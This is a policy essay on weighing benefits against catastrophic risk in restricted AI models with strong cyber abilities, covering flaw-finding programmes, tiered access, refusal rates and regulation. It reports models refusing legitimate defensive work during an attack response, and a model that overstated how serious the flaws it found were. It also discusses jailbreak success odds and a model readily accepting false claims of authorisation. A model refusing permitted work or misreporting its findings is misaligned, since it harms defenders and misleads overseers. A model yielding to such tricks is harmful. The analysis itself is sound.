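Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (May 2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious (high- or critical-severity) flaws. For the open-source part, outside security firms checked most of a sample of 1,752 flaws that the model had rated as serious, and Anthropic checked the rest. They confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 as serious, so the model's count of serious flaws in the sample was about 60 percent too high.

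Repairs were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. The Cloud Security Alliance, which appears to include flaws of every severity, counts 97 patched out of 1,596 reported. Anthropic expected many more patches, because maintainers normally have 90 days to act before anyone publishes a flaw. But it acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded and that some had asked it to slow down.

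Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a patch, so counting discoveries overstates the benefit, as counting lines of code does. The delay in patching also affects who should get access next. Suppose maintainers can repair 100 serious flaws a month and the existing partners already report 500. Another partner that only finds flaws would add risk and almost no benefit. Paying more people to write patches would increase the benefit without giving anyone else access to the model.

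In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. Anthropic's reason for secrecy, that the details would help attackers, is sound only until users have installed the patches.

Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Anthropic's best evidence against his claim comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator would need this kind of comparison to estimate the gain over a safer substitute. Mozilla's comparison wasn't controlled, though, since the two versions differed and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

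Some of the later evidence comes from public agencies, though OpenAI chose which results to report. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, two European Union cybersecurity bodies used AI models to review 27 software projects for flaws. Maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95 percent of them. In Poland, the national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in router software. The team confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped attacks it had already observed, which is much better evidence of benefit than a count of flaws.

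These results suggest that the benefits are real, but none comes with an estimate of the catastrophic risk that access added, so nobody can use them to calculate a benefit-to-risk ratio.

### One model under two levels of safeguards

Since June 2026 Anthropic has also offered one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the September version. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards meant to block work on biological weapons or attacks on public infrastructure. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those safeguards relaxed for vetted users. Biologists apply through one programme, and Anthropic planned to admit security experts through another. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch.

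An invented example shows the benefit of this split. Suppose giving vetted laboratories the model's full biological abilities yields $400 million a year and adds 4 units of risk of the million-death attack. Giving them to everyone else would yield another $100 million and add 200 units. Access for the laboratories yields $100 million per unit of risk, while access for everyone else yields $0.5 million, so at a price of $10 million per unit, only the laboratories should have access. If one rule applied to every customer, society would have to give up the $400 million or accept the extra 200 units. Anthropic hasn't published figures like these, so outsiders can't tell whether it gives access to the right customers.

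Anthropic also distinguishes between tasks within cybersecurity. Anyone can use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, but its safeguards block riskier work. Business customers can buy Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan their code and suggest patches for people to review. They get much of the defensive benefit without direct access to the more permissive model.

The safeguards also block some harmless work. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The rate may be much higher for security researchers, who are among those with the most to gain from the model.

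The remaining risk depends on whether Anthropic can tell who its users are and what they intend. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also found that the model accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. This is a serious weakness in a system that gives different users different permissions.

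Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company now assigns each approved organisation a tier that determines its permitted security uses. These tiers resemble risk allowances, but they limit tasks without quantifying the risk.

### OpenAI's limits on Astra

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model widely but limit advanced security work to a small group of testers at first, then extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's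 advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies on refusals, filters and monitoring. In tests designed to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for its predecessor. But if each trick had an independent 8.5 percent chance of working, someone who tried 20 of them would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once, unless the filters or monitoring intervened.

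Refusals can also block the uses that offer the most benefit. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but Anthropic's safeguards made the models refuse. According to Forlini, the company used an open-source Chinese model instead.

In August OpenAI offered vetted defenders a less restricted model. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from all the leading developers. In November OpenAI released a stronger version, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected customers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a Mozilla engineer confirming that the model found serious flaws even after several earlier AI models had helped secure the browser.

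Some researchers still think the limits are too strict. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports their complaint that Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. If open-weight models are as capable as the restricted ones, withholding the latter loses benefits and prevents few attacks. If open-weight models are much weaker, the limits may still prevent attacks that nothing else would.

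### Who chooses the beneficiaries?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which defenders to help, and they also sell to defenders. Forlini reports that OpenAI sees defensive security as a critical source of revenue. This gives the companies a reason to favour large customers over a volunteer project whose code is just as widely used. Anthropic's free usage and its $4 million in donations to open-source security groups reduce this problem, but they don't give the excluded groups any say in who gets help.

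Project Glasswing had no Indian members at first. According to The Tech Portal, the industry association Nasscom reportedly objected that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. This was a strong argument by Anthropic's criterion, because a flaw in that code could harm people everywhere. Anthropic later included India in its expansion but didn't name the recipients.

The US government has also chosen who gets access. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 for national security reasons (The News International, *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations*, 2026). Two weeks later it allowed more than 100 "trusted" US companies and institutions to use the model (The Business Times, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations*, 2026). Access then depended on a national interest instead of a company's commercial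 interest, but a foreign hospital supplier might have put the model to better use than some of the approved American organisations.

People in different countries may not agree on what counts as a benefit. The Indian Express' *Centre's key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the US National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. An American official might count that as a benefit and an Indian official as a danger. India's cybersecurity agency recently received access to Mythos, but ran only small experiments because it was wary of sending sensitive data to servers it didn't control.

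### Regulating models, uses or companies

A government that wanted to make these choices by law would have to decide what to regulate. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, explains the two usual answers.

Model-based regulation puts duties on the developer of a powerful model and leaves its customers free to use it as they like. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that the amount of computation used in training is becoming a poor guide to danger. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that could outperform many leading models at coding and mathematics. It was one of a new kind of model that performs better when it uses more computing power on each answer.

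Use-based regulation puts the duties on organisations that apply AI, such as hospitals and banks, and leaves developers free to experiment. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it can be even more burdensome, because many more organisations have to comply and some will decide not to use AI at all.

A regulator who wants to rank uses needs rules about uses, since a rule about a model applies equally to vaccine design and advertising. But rules about uses alone don't cover the danger from building and storing the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the main rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing power. Regulators could then examine everything such a company does, including how it guards its secrets and prevents sabotage by insiders.

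Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach would suit risk allowances, although they don't discuss them. If a regulator allows a company 30 units of risk, and building and storing its models takes up 12, the company has 18 left to divide among its uses. If the regulator controlled only uses, nobody would count the 12 units. If it gave each model its own allowance, the company could increase its total by building another model. Even with one allowance for the whole company, the regulator would still need to compare the uses that share the 18 units.

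### What the law asks about benefits

Current law focuses much more on how companies manage risk than on what society gets in return. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* summarises the two main sets of rules. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria for risk management. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. The summary mentions no requirement in either set of rules for developers to show that the benefits justify the remaining risk.

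Anthropic's own documents follow the same division. The framework it wrote to comply with the European and Californian rules covers how it assesses and reduces risk, while its promise to weigh benefits is in a separate company policy. Fining companies for breaking their own promises may also discourage them from making precise ones, because it would be much harder to prove that a developer broke a promise to keep risk "acceptable" than a promise to stay below 10 units of risk.

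The federal order against Mythos 5 was an export control based on national security. OpenAI and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems. They will study whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work, but ITPro describes no plan for them to assess benefits. The same week, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general accused it of putting growth ahead of safety.

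The companies have conceded that they shouldn't settle the trade-off between risk and benefit alone. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, writes that deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse", a wide range of participants and suitable institutions. Its report doesn't propose a procedure or say what developers should do until one exists, so its members still decide for themselves.
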